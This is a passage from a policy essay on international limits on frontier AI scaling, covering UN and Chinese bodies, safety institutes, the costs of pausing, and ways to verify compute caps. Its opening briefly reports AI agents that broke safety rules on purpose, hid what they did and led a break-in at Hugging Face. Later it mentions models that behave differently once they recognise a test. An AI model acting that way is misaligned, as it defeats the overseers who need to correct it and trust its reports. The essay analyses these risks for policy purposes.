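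The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, came out two months after OpenAI disclosed its role. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that agents trained with today's methods may form their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

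This sort of evidence could lower *x*, because the danger it describes would threaten the racing country too. But a government that wants to keep scaling can accept the cybersecurity lesson and tell its companies to isolate their agents better. The panel will not tell it to do more. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations in their July report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

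The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva that month, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That is a poor starting point for limiting scaling, since most governments came to Geneva wanting more AI. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorised any session after that.

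### China's rival organisation

China has meanwhile created its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan but no Western country. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), WAICO aims for AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) presents WAICO as an attempt to shape global rules outside the UN system, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

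WAICO's main attraction for members is access to technology and skills. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years at the same conference. Chinese companies also give away capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Participants in the Brookings meeting thought these models had done more for poorer countries than China's diplomatic promises had. They described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments.

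WAICO could still spread Chinese safety standards, because countries that build on Chinese models have a practical reason to use Chinese tests. That would be soft power in Nye's sense, but Beijing would first have to want strict standards. Members also have alternatives. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, and seems to see no conflict between them. If either organisation began to demand restraint, a country that belongs to both could align more closely with the other.

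### How safety institutes spread

AI safety institutes are probably the purest example of soft power so far. The United Kingdom and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada soon followed without being threatened or paid to do so. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to coordinate their work. An international network began meeting that November, without China, and its members have since tested some models together.

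Unlike the Financial Action Task Force, which ranks countries by the strength of their money-laundering rules, the network compares only models, so a government with weak AI rules faces no official embarrassment. The institutes also depend on domestic politics. In 2025 the British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre now has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But Trump's June 2026 order on early access to frontier models put the Treasury and the security agencies in charge and gave the centre's parent agency only a consultative role.

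Countries may be able to hold technical talks even when they cannot agree on a limit. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that American and Chinese experts could compare ways to test for loss of control, or to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Neither country would have to accept a binding restraint first. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejects an arms control framework for now, partly because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thinks standards and guidelines are more realistic. Better tests would make Chinese and American models safer at any given size, but they could also make both governments more comfortable with building larger ones.

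### What China requires of its developers

China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does. Under interim measures from 2023, a company that offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government. The chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". To pass the tests in a 2024 technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

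None of these rules caps training compute. The 2023 measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. If a Chinese company had built the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, the measures would not have covered it.

China addresses frontier risk more in guidance than in binding rules. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the loss of human control. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory also helped write a risk framework with "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings.

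In December 2024, seven months after Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, agreed to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, and study frontier risks, but they did not name any capability at which they would stop training.

Domestic aims explain China's binding AI rules much better than foreign opinion does. The rules are strictest on political speech and loosest on the training of very powerful models, which is what worries foreigners most. If foreign opinion were the main cause, the reverse should be true. The Communist Party wants to control what chatbots tell its citizens, and Xi's promise to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable" fits that aim as well as it fits fears of superintelligence.

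Foreign ideas probably influenced the guidance and the companies' pledges. The Chinese companies' pledge came soon after a similar international one, and the risk categories that Tanner and colleagues mention came from reports by international experts. But Chinese scientists may have reached the same conclusions independently. Participants in the Brookings meeting disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of human-level AI.

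American appeals are less persuasive when they come with chip controls. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes Beijing's reaction to Amodei's essay, which combined the two. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and a state newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook. A day after the ministry's statement, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries increasingly needed to cooperate on AI. Beijing may be open to arguments about AI's dangers but reject them from someone who also wants to keep China behind.

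### G42 and Malaysia

In two other cases, a company and a government each changed course to stay on good terms with Washington, which at first looks like good evidence for soft power. The company is G42, the leading AI firm in the United Arab Emirates, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser. It used Chinese equipment and held shares in Chinese companies, which worried American officials. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings by February 2024.

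In October 2023, however, the United States had begun requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to the Emirates. G42 could not build large data centres without American chips, so Washington could cripple its plans by refusing the licences. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, under a security agreement that both governments had helped to shape. G42 thus faced a threat and received a payment, both of which Nye's definition of soft power excludes. He would call the combination "smart power" if attraction also played a part. It may have, because the Emirates value their security ties with the United States and G42 could have tried to manage with Huawei's chips.

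The break with China did not slow AI down. Washington had used its influence to decide whose technology the Emirates would scale with. In May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. If each H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the campus could power about 3.5 million of them.

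On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips would need a permit and must give at least 30 days' notice. The rule took effect immediately, which supports the claim that national rules can be introduced quickly. The ministry said it was closing a gap in the country's controls and would not tolerate evasion.

Malaysia had strong commercial reasons to act. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the US Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, out of concern that smugglers were sending the chips on to China. Malaysia was building a large data-centre industry that depended on those chips. It was also negotiating with Trump, who a week before the announcement had threatened its exports with a 25% tariff. Malaysian officials may have valued good relations for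 their own sake, but it is impossible to separate that motive from their interest in chips and tariffs.

Neither the Emirates nor Malaysia shows that goodwill alone was enough, because neither government could count on keeping its chips and trade if it left its rules unchanged. Malaysia's permit rule also restricted only where chips could go, and data centres in the country remained free to train models of any size. The rule did not keep American restrictions away permanently, since the US rules of November 2026 require a licence for advanced chips going to Malaysia.

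## The case against international limits

Treaties, sanctions and diplomacy make sense only if the benefits of slower scaling outweigh its harms. In a 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, asks whether governments should want a limit that worked perfectly, with every country complying and a sensible way to lift it. He also asks what would happen if real governments, which distrust one another, tried to build one. He thinks a perfect limit would be worth having for at least a few years. His doubts are mostly about practice, because governments may never agree, some countries or developers may evade the limit, or the attempt may leave the world worse off.

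Delayed medicine would be a harm even if every country complied with the limits. The other objections concern how limits would in practice affect national security, political power and the race that might follow.

### Losing a lead

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that American security depends on staying ahead in AI, because the technology already strengthens cyber defences and autonomous systems and will give the countries that control it power over those that don't. If the United States accepts limits, they expect its rivals to catch up or pull ahead. They don't object to talks about safety, but they think signing anything binding would be foolish, because countries cheat when their security is at stake and no agreement will ever bind illiberal ones.

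Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 revived the argument against international limits. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that President Trump called the push a conspiracy that helps China, while Chinese state media called it an American plan to contain China. Amodei wants models to be tested before release and to have an owner who can withdraw them if they are faulty, but Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, points out that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that strangers have already downloaded. Leavy fears that such rules would stop American companies from competing with Chinese open-weight models such as Qwen, which people downloaded three billion times in six months.

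Much of this criticism is aimed at a unilateral American pause, which hardly anyone proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a mock dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps replying that America can't pause alone. It quotes the activist group Pause AI, which wants a treaty that China also signs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes that no country should stop by itself and fall behind. The treaty drafts described earlier would also bind China, so their limits would apply to Chinese models such as Qwen.

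Amodei's plan is a less clear case. He says pacing need not give up the American lead, but under it companies in democracies could slow down before China agreed to anything. If chips got past the controls in the meantime, the slowdown would be as one-sided as Leavy fears.

McBride and Thierer think a mutual limit would become unilateral as soon as the other side cheated, so their objection depends on whether inspectors could catch cheating. They say inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which companies would refuse. That is true of an agreement on how AI systems behave, but a cap on training compute would require less access, since inspectors could check much of it by counting chips and the hours they run.

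Suppose inspection did work. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country that builds superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of extinction. The risk is 60% if its rival builds it first and 10% if neither rushes. To see what follows, let a world led by the country itself be worth 1, extinction 0, and a world led by the rival *v*. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5. Suppose joint restraint leads to a world halfway in value between the two countries' preferred ones. It is then worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, and restraint is better when

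*v* > 0.11.

So a government should hold back if its rival does, unless it thinks a world led by the rival is nearly as bad as extinction. But if all three risks are divided by five, to 10%, 12% and 2%, holding back when the rival does is the better choice only if *v* is above 0.84. Few people in Washington would rate a world led by Beijing that highly. The argument about the lead therefore depends largely on the size of the risk, which McBride and Thierer consider exaggerated.

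Even if every country honored a mutual limit, the leader could lose secrets to its rivals. Carlsmith points out that someone has to decide when the next step is safe, and may need to see a developer's most valuable secrets to do so. An American company would have to assume that whatever it showed an international body would reach China. MIRI's joint inspections and Plan A's published methods both carry this risk. A treaty could avoid the problem by halting all scaling, but it would then have no good way to let anyone resume.

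A lead in AI can also provoke an attack, as the logic of sabotage suggests. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) add that rivals who believed American AI could shift the balance of power might attack even if it could not. The paper suggests that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten others. This could make Americans safer without any cap on training, but rivals would have to be convinced.

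### What a year of delay costs

Any limit that works will postpone the cures and economic growth that AI might bring. Amodei wants to slow AI down, but he also thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, has tried to estimate the cost. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient whose disease will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, and launching had a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching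 would lengthen the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That number is startling but has little bearing on a temporary limit. It also depends on superintelligence curing aging. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

Bostrom's timing model is more useful. In it, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people die at 2.5% a year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in AI risk outweighs the chance of dying before a successful launch. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. Growth would enter the model as a better quality of life after the launch, which shortens the wait only modestly because the extra years of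 life already count for so much.

Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is roughly three times too high for the first years of a delay. About 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, and Carlsmith uses 0.75%. With Carlsmith's rate, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of about 11 years for the 20% case, up from eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because the death rate for people now alive will rise as they age, but the case for hurrying is clearly much weaker than the eight-month figure suggests.

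Bostrom also counts only people alive today, and says that a full assessment would need to include future generations. Carlsmith thinks they should weigh heavily. For humanity as a whole, the danger of waiting is that a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster ends civilisation first, and he puts the chance of that at 0.1% a year. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, with the exact threshold depending on how much weight the living get. He expects safety research to achieve that for some years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises advocates who would keep a limit until someone had a formal proof of safety, because waiting for a proof has drawbacks too.

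Limits needn't delay all the benefits of AI. MIRI's draft exempts drug discovery, for example, and *Keep the Future Human* would allow narrow systems, general systems up to human level, and "oracles" that answer questions but don't act. Carlsmith agrees that such tools could do a lot of good but suspects they would fall further short of superintelligence than their supporters hope.

### Who would hold the power

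Making sure that nobody is building a dangerous system requires monitoring the places where people could build one. Bostrom warns that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world in a totalitarian direction. Carlsmith, who supports limits, says that monitoring chips is already somewhat frightening and that monitoring research closely enough to rule out secret projects would be much worse.

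He worries most about giving the power to forbid AI to whoever has the power to build it. Within one country, a regulator can keep the two powers separate. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. No neutral body has that kind of authority over both the United States and China. Governments might therefore merge their AI work into a single project, or one country might become militarily strong enough to enforce the limits on everyone else.

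A treaty could also entrench today's leaders. MIRI's draft would entrench the United States and China by giving them control of its council. It would also entrench companies that already own models above the cap, because they could keep selling those models while no newcomer could train a rival. Miotti's ban on using such models avoids this second problem, but users would lose access to them.

Voluntary pacing has a related weakness. Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei compares his evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf says those supervisors matter only because a government can impose serious penalties. This is an argument for giving the state more power over AI companies, which critics of an enforcement authority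 fear.

Supporters of limits have suggested several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Suggested by | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow powers under multilateral control | Scher and colleagues | Officials still decide which research is too dangerous |
| Several independent oversight bodies | Carlsmith | Their staff come from states that distrust one another |
| An expiry date | Carlsmith, Finke | The danger may outlast it |
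| Transparency requirements | Carlsmith | Some evidence of cheating will come from spies |

The expiry date matters most, because a global limit could be hard to end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people in charge will usually not be very old or very ill, so they can put off the decision, and their successors may do the same. In an ordinary market a competitor would eventually force the decision, but a worldwide limit would leave no competitor to do so.

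The best reply, from Scher and colleagues, is that a race without limits also concentrates power. Axios reported that the AI Futures Project wants its proposed slowdown to spread power across more companies and countries. Extra time could also help countries adapt their laws. But Carlsmith cautions that extra time helps less reliably here than in safety research. Power can become more concentrated during a pause, whereas safety researchers seldom forget what they have learned.

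### A faster race afterwards

A pause may also make AI more dangerous when it ends. Suppose a treaty stops only large training runs, for two years. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles each year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, developers end the pause with 4 × 9 = 36 times as much effective computing power as they had at the start, and could use it all in their next model. Without the pause, society would have had two years to adapt to the intermediate models, and researchers could have found the faults of each before anyone built the next.

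This argument assumes that chips and methods would keep accumulating, that the limit would end abruptly, and that a sudden jump is more dangerous than a steady climb to the same level. Whether the first assumption holds depends on the treaty's terms. If chip production only replaced worn-out chips and restrictions on research held the improvement in methods to 30% a year, the combined gain over two years would be a factor of only 1.7. This is one reason MIRI's draft covers research and lets its council limit chip production. These provisions also require the most intrusive monitoring, so a treaty that does more to prevent the jump makes the problem of power worse.

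Governments could also lift the limit gradually, which avoids part of the danger. But clearing a 36-fold backlog in two years, while chips and methods kept improving at the old rate, would require effective computing power to grow 36-fold a year, compared with the normal sixfold. A backlog also builds up if governments slow development from the start. Four years at half the normal pace puts developers two years behind where they could have been, with the same 36-fold backlog, though researchers can study every stage on the way.

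For this reason several writers prefer a slowdown to a halt. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* for moving slowly through the critical ranges of capability, where efforts to reduce risk achieve the most. Carlsmith would set a safety standard for each new level of capability and keep the controls in place after developers met it. Under his approach, the whole backlog would not be released at once unless the agreement collapsed.

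Bostrom advises developing AI quickly until a system is capable of becoming dangerous, then slowing down ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after developers have such a system, because they can then test it directly. A pause at that point might need to last only months or a few years, while one that came too early might achieve little and leave the public unwilling to accept another.

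Governments that wait may no longer be able to act. *The Closing Window* (2026), a MIRI paper, examines which developments could make AI harder to restrain by the time governments want to. A late pause also needs inspectors and agreed procedures ready in advance, and someone has to recognize when it is needed. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing before the Hugging Face break-in.

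Work could also move to less careful developers. Bostrom says these could include secret laboratories, uncooperative states and, if a pause exempts national security, the armed forces. The certification scheme of Trager and his colleagues has that exemption. Driving work abroad is dangerous only if developers there can get enough chips, so a limit backed by control of the chip supply would be less vulnerable to this problem than one that relied on researchers not moving. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could probably use control of the chip supply to prevent dangerous projects for a few years, but he is much less hopeful that it could do so for decades.

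### Which instruments are exposed

Any measure that slows AI also delays its benefits. Sanctions differ in who bears the delay, because a country that withholds chips mainly slows progress in the country it targets, where patients who might have benefited had no say in the decision.

The worry about losing a lead applies to any government that restrains its own companies, and most of all to one that relies on soft power, hoping others will follow its example. Supporters of a treaty can reply that its limits are mutual, but restraint meant as an example is unilateral until others copy it. A government can limit the damage by restraining its companies only while they remain ahead. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive, since it needs no enforcement body and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart.

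Only a treaty would need an international authority with power over its own members, but sanctions can also concentrate power. A country that used chip controls to gain an overwhelming lead and then dictated terms would be the single dominant enforcer that Carlsmith fears, with no council to restrain it. National self-regulation raises this concern least, because states already regulate dangerous industries at home.

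A sudden jump is most likely if a treaty collapses, because that could free developers in every country at once. National rules would probably lapse at different times, though they would let more work move abroad in the meantime.

A short agreement would reduce several of these problems. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were nearly level when dangerous systems were close, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. At the growth rates above, a six-month suspension would leave a backlog of about 2.4 times, compared with 36 times after a two-year suspension.

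## Could violations be detected, and would a cap keep working?

An inspector can confirm that a data centre is idle by visiting it and reading the power meters. But if an agreement lasts for years or lets some work continue, inspectors would have to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they compute. If the agreement also restricts research, inspectors would need to know what researchers are working on.

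| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records and a chip registry | How many chips exist and who owns them | Within a year | Poor records for chips already sold |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large undeclared data centres | Now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| On-site inspection | Missing chips and misuse of known ones | Now, if governments consent | Exposes secrets |
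| Network taps and sensors beside the chips | What known chips compute | Needs development | Unproven against an operator who wants to deceive |
| Mechanisms inside the chips | Location and amount of computing | Two years at the earliest, and longer for wide use | Both sides must trust the design |
| Auditors inside companies | Experiments, training plans and research | Now, if governments consent | See only companies they know about |
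| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Secret projects | Now | Nobody knows how often they would succeed |

No single detection method has to be reliable if several are combined. In the two-country example, a penalty of 2 deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 50%. Three independent checks that each have a 21% chance of catching a violation have a 51% chance together (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51). In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. But some layers can fail together. For example, a secret project known only to a few loyal people may escape both a whistleblower programme and staff interviews.

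### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest to count. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), so inspectors could realistically track every new chip from the factory, as MIRI's draft requires.

Inspectors who visit a data centre need to check only a random sample of the chips it has declared. If 5% are missing, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 1% are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. These sample sizes are almost the same for a site with 100,000 chips as for one with 10,000. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a variant without visits, in which the buyer must send back chips at short notice. Governments could try such methods on exports first and use them in an AI agreement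 later.

Chips that companies have already sold are the larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from Epoch AI's data, which link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. If those chips were H100s split among 100 secret sites, each site could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty in about 28 hours, at the chip speed MIRI assumes.

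### Finding hidden data centres

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for a building of its size. One open-source project trained software to recognise such sites in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the project's sample but missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

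Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as any one of millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide with at least that much power. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to visit 100 to 300 sites that had broken no rules.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Satellites might therefore expose most secret runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. They are unlikely to expose a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 of these chips could finish in 12 days. Detecting violations of a cap as low as MIRI's depends much more on counting chips and on human sources.

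Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that as any threshold falls, finding hidden chips would become impractical first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known ones would still work. They caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also depends on nobody hiding the site. A state that tried hard might conceal 10,000 chips, or even 100,000, though the larger number would be difficult.

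### What known chips compute

If an agreement bans all use of a group of chips, inspectors can switch them off and check that they stay off. Permitted use is harder to police, because an operator can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a new model the next.

One solution is to account for how the chips' time is used. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose its operator declares jobs that used 700,000 of them, and inspectors confirm the declarations by rerunning a random selection of the jobs. The other 20,000 chip-hours are enough for about 7 × 10²² FLOP, so the site cannot have trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. But several sites could pool their unexplained hours, or one site could accumulate them over many months. Inspectors would also need a computer that both countries trusted for the reruns, which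 Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Devices attached to the outside of the chips could reduce the need to see the code. Some would measure power use, and others would record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores this approach. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

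Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside it but a very slow link to the outside. It could still send text to users but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to check that nobody added faster links.

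Security features inside the chips might eventually give the most precise information. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. A secure meter that counts a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years if governments ordered it today. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

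A separate secure processor, sealed in with an existing chip, could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version that proves a chip's location would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and install. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Ansari suggests that even if the hardware could be defeated, it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

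### Auditors, whistleblowers and spies

Governments can already recruit people to report things that instruments miss. A whistleblower might reveal a data centre that no registry lists. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use but cannot say how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can act without the other country's consent, but their evidence is harder to show to third parties, which matters if a group of states has to agree on a penalty.

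Auditors can question a company's account of its own work. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. METR thought a staff survey that Anthropic cited was too small and crude to reveal much about the risk. But Anthropic had agreed to the review. After its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said that its methods would not be robust against a developer who tried to game them.

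### Could inspections begin without new technology?

In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja say they think the United States and China could begin a slowdown as soon as they wanted one. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which each country's inspectors would work inside the other's frontier companies. The inspectors could question staff and read code, messages and work logs, but not change anything. Companies already keep most of these records for their own use. With this much access, inspectors could check rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a limit on how long AI agents may do research without supervision.

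IFP is less confident. It calls verification technology immature and says that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work on it. It wants the American government to fund prototypes, build a data centre that outsiders can verify, and run contests in which teams win prizes for breaking mock agreements undetected. IFP says a deal made today would probably require large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down.

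Both sides accept that intrusive inspections could work with existing tools, but they disagree about how much a country would lose by letting a rival's inspectors see its secrets. Choussat and Khoja assume it would lose little, because AI companies are so easy to spy on that their secrets leak anyway. IFP wants technology that can confirm compliance while keeping the secrets hidden.

Choussat and Khoja are probably too optimistic about this. An inspector who can read everything gets all the secrets at once, whereas a spy gets only some of them, often late. The inspector's government also keeps what it has learned if the agreement collapses. But a country that leads mainly because it has more chips could accept revealing its methods, since a rival would lack the computing power to make full use of them.

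Access also helps only if inspectors understand what they see. Even OpenAI took weeks to connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and METR needed 11 weeks to assess one cooperative company. Choussat and Khoja propose letting inspectors use AI systems to search the records, which would save time but require both governments to trust those systems.

Some compromises would reveal less. The UN board suggests neutral data centres that both sides build and guard together, where one country could run tests on the other's model without obtaining a copy. IFP describes an AI inspector that would read sensitive files, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory. Chinese and Western researchers have also begun to work on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could widen the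 range of risks on which their governments can cooperate.

### What nuclear inspectors counted

Choussat and Khoja point out that Americans and Russians spent more than two decades inspecting each other's military bases. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors checked missiles and launchers against declared lists and confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side also kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left the gates.

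The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its negotiators assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could check up to ten times a year that a missile carried no more than that number. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020, and the inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

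This history shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors at some of their most sensitive sites and can later refuse them. It is a weaker guide to how AI inspections would work. New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the world has more than 20 million frontier AI chips. New START also limited the missiles themselves, and a missile that inspectors count will usually still exist a month later. AI chips are legal, and the violation would be a computation that may finish within a day. Eighteen visits a year would miss most such violations unless the chips kept records that nobody could falsify.

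The posts at Votkinsk and Magna are therefore a better model than the short visits. Inspectors could watch chip factory gates in much the same way. For data centres, a closer precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Nuclear inspections also exposed fewer secrets than AI inspections might. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design, but an inspector who reads a company's training code may learn how to build its model.

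### Why research is harder to check than chips

A cap on compute becomes less effective as methods improve, which is why MIRI's draft also bans some research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that governments could use to enforce such a ban. Eight address secret projects, 12 address organisations that governments already know about, and five check what declared chips are doing. The other three aim to keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

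Research leaves far less physical evidence than a large training run. Scher cites a study of two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers developed about half of the models' algorithmic innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. MIRI's draft leaves clusters twice that size unregistered, so a researcher could do a lot of banned work on unmonitored chips.

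The ban's blurred boundary would also make violations harder to prove. AI systems that can do research would make violations easier to hide, because a secret project that had one could copy it instead of recruiting scarce experts. Scher sees a partial advantage in AI systems replacing experts, since closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

Governments could also keep track of many of the people who can advance frontier AI, since there are probably only tens of thousands of them. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them, which makes their work easier to detect. Scher guesses that making this research illegal would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

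He considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising ways to find secret projects. American financial regulators offer a model for encouraging whistleblowers. They pay informants 10–30% of the penalties they collect and have paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. For known organisations, he prefers automated review of code and of what people ask AI models to do, with a human looking only at suspicious cases.

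Checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods is also promising. A secret team might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but to benefit fully it would want to use the algorithm in a large data centre. If inspectors review all training code in large data centres, the team cannot use its invention there without revealing it. This works only if inspectors know about nearly all large data centres, and Scher thinks secret ones are the hardest problem.

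Inspectors may also need legal powers to search private sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host cannot refuse, though no member has ever demanded one.

### How fast a fixed cap decays

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every *h* months. After *t* months, a fixed cap allows a model as capable as one that would have needed

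2^(*t*/*h*)

times as much compute at the start. If the halving time is 12 months, 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 8 × 10²⁴ after three years. If it is eight months, the factor is about 23.

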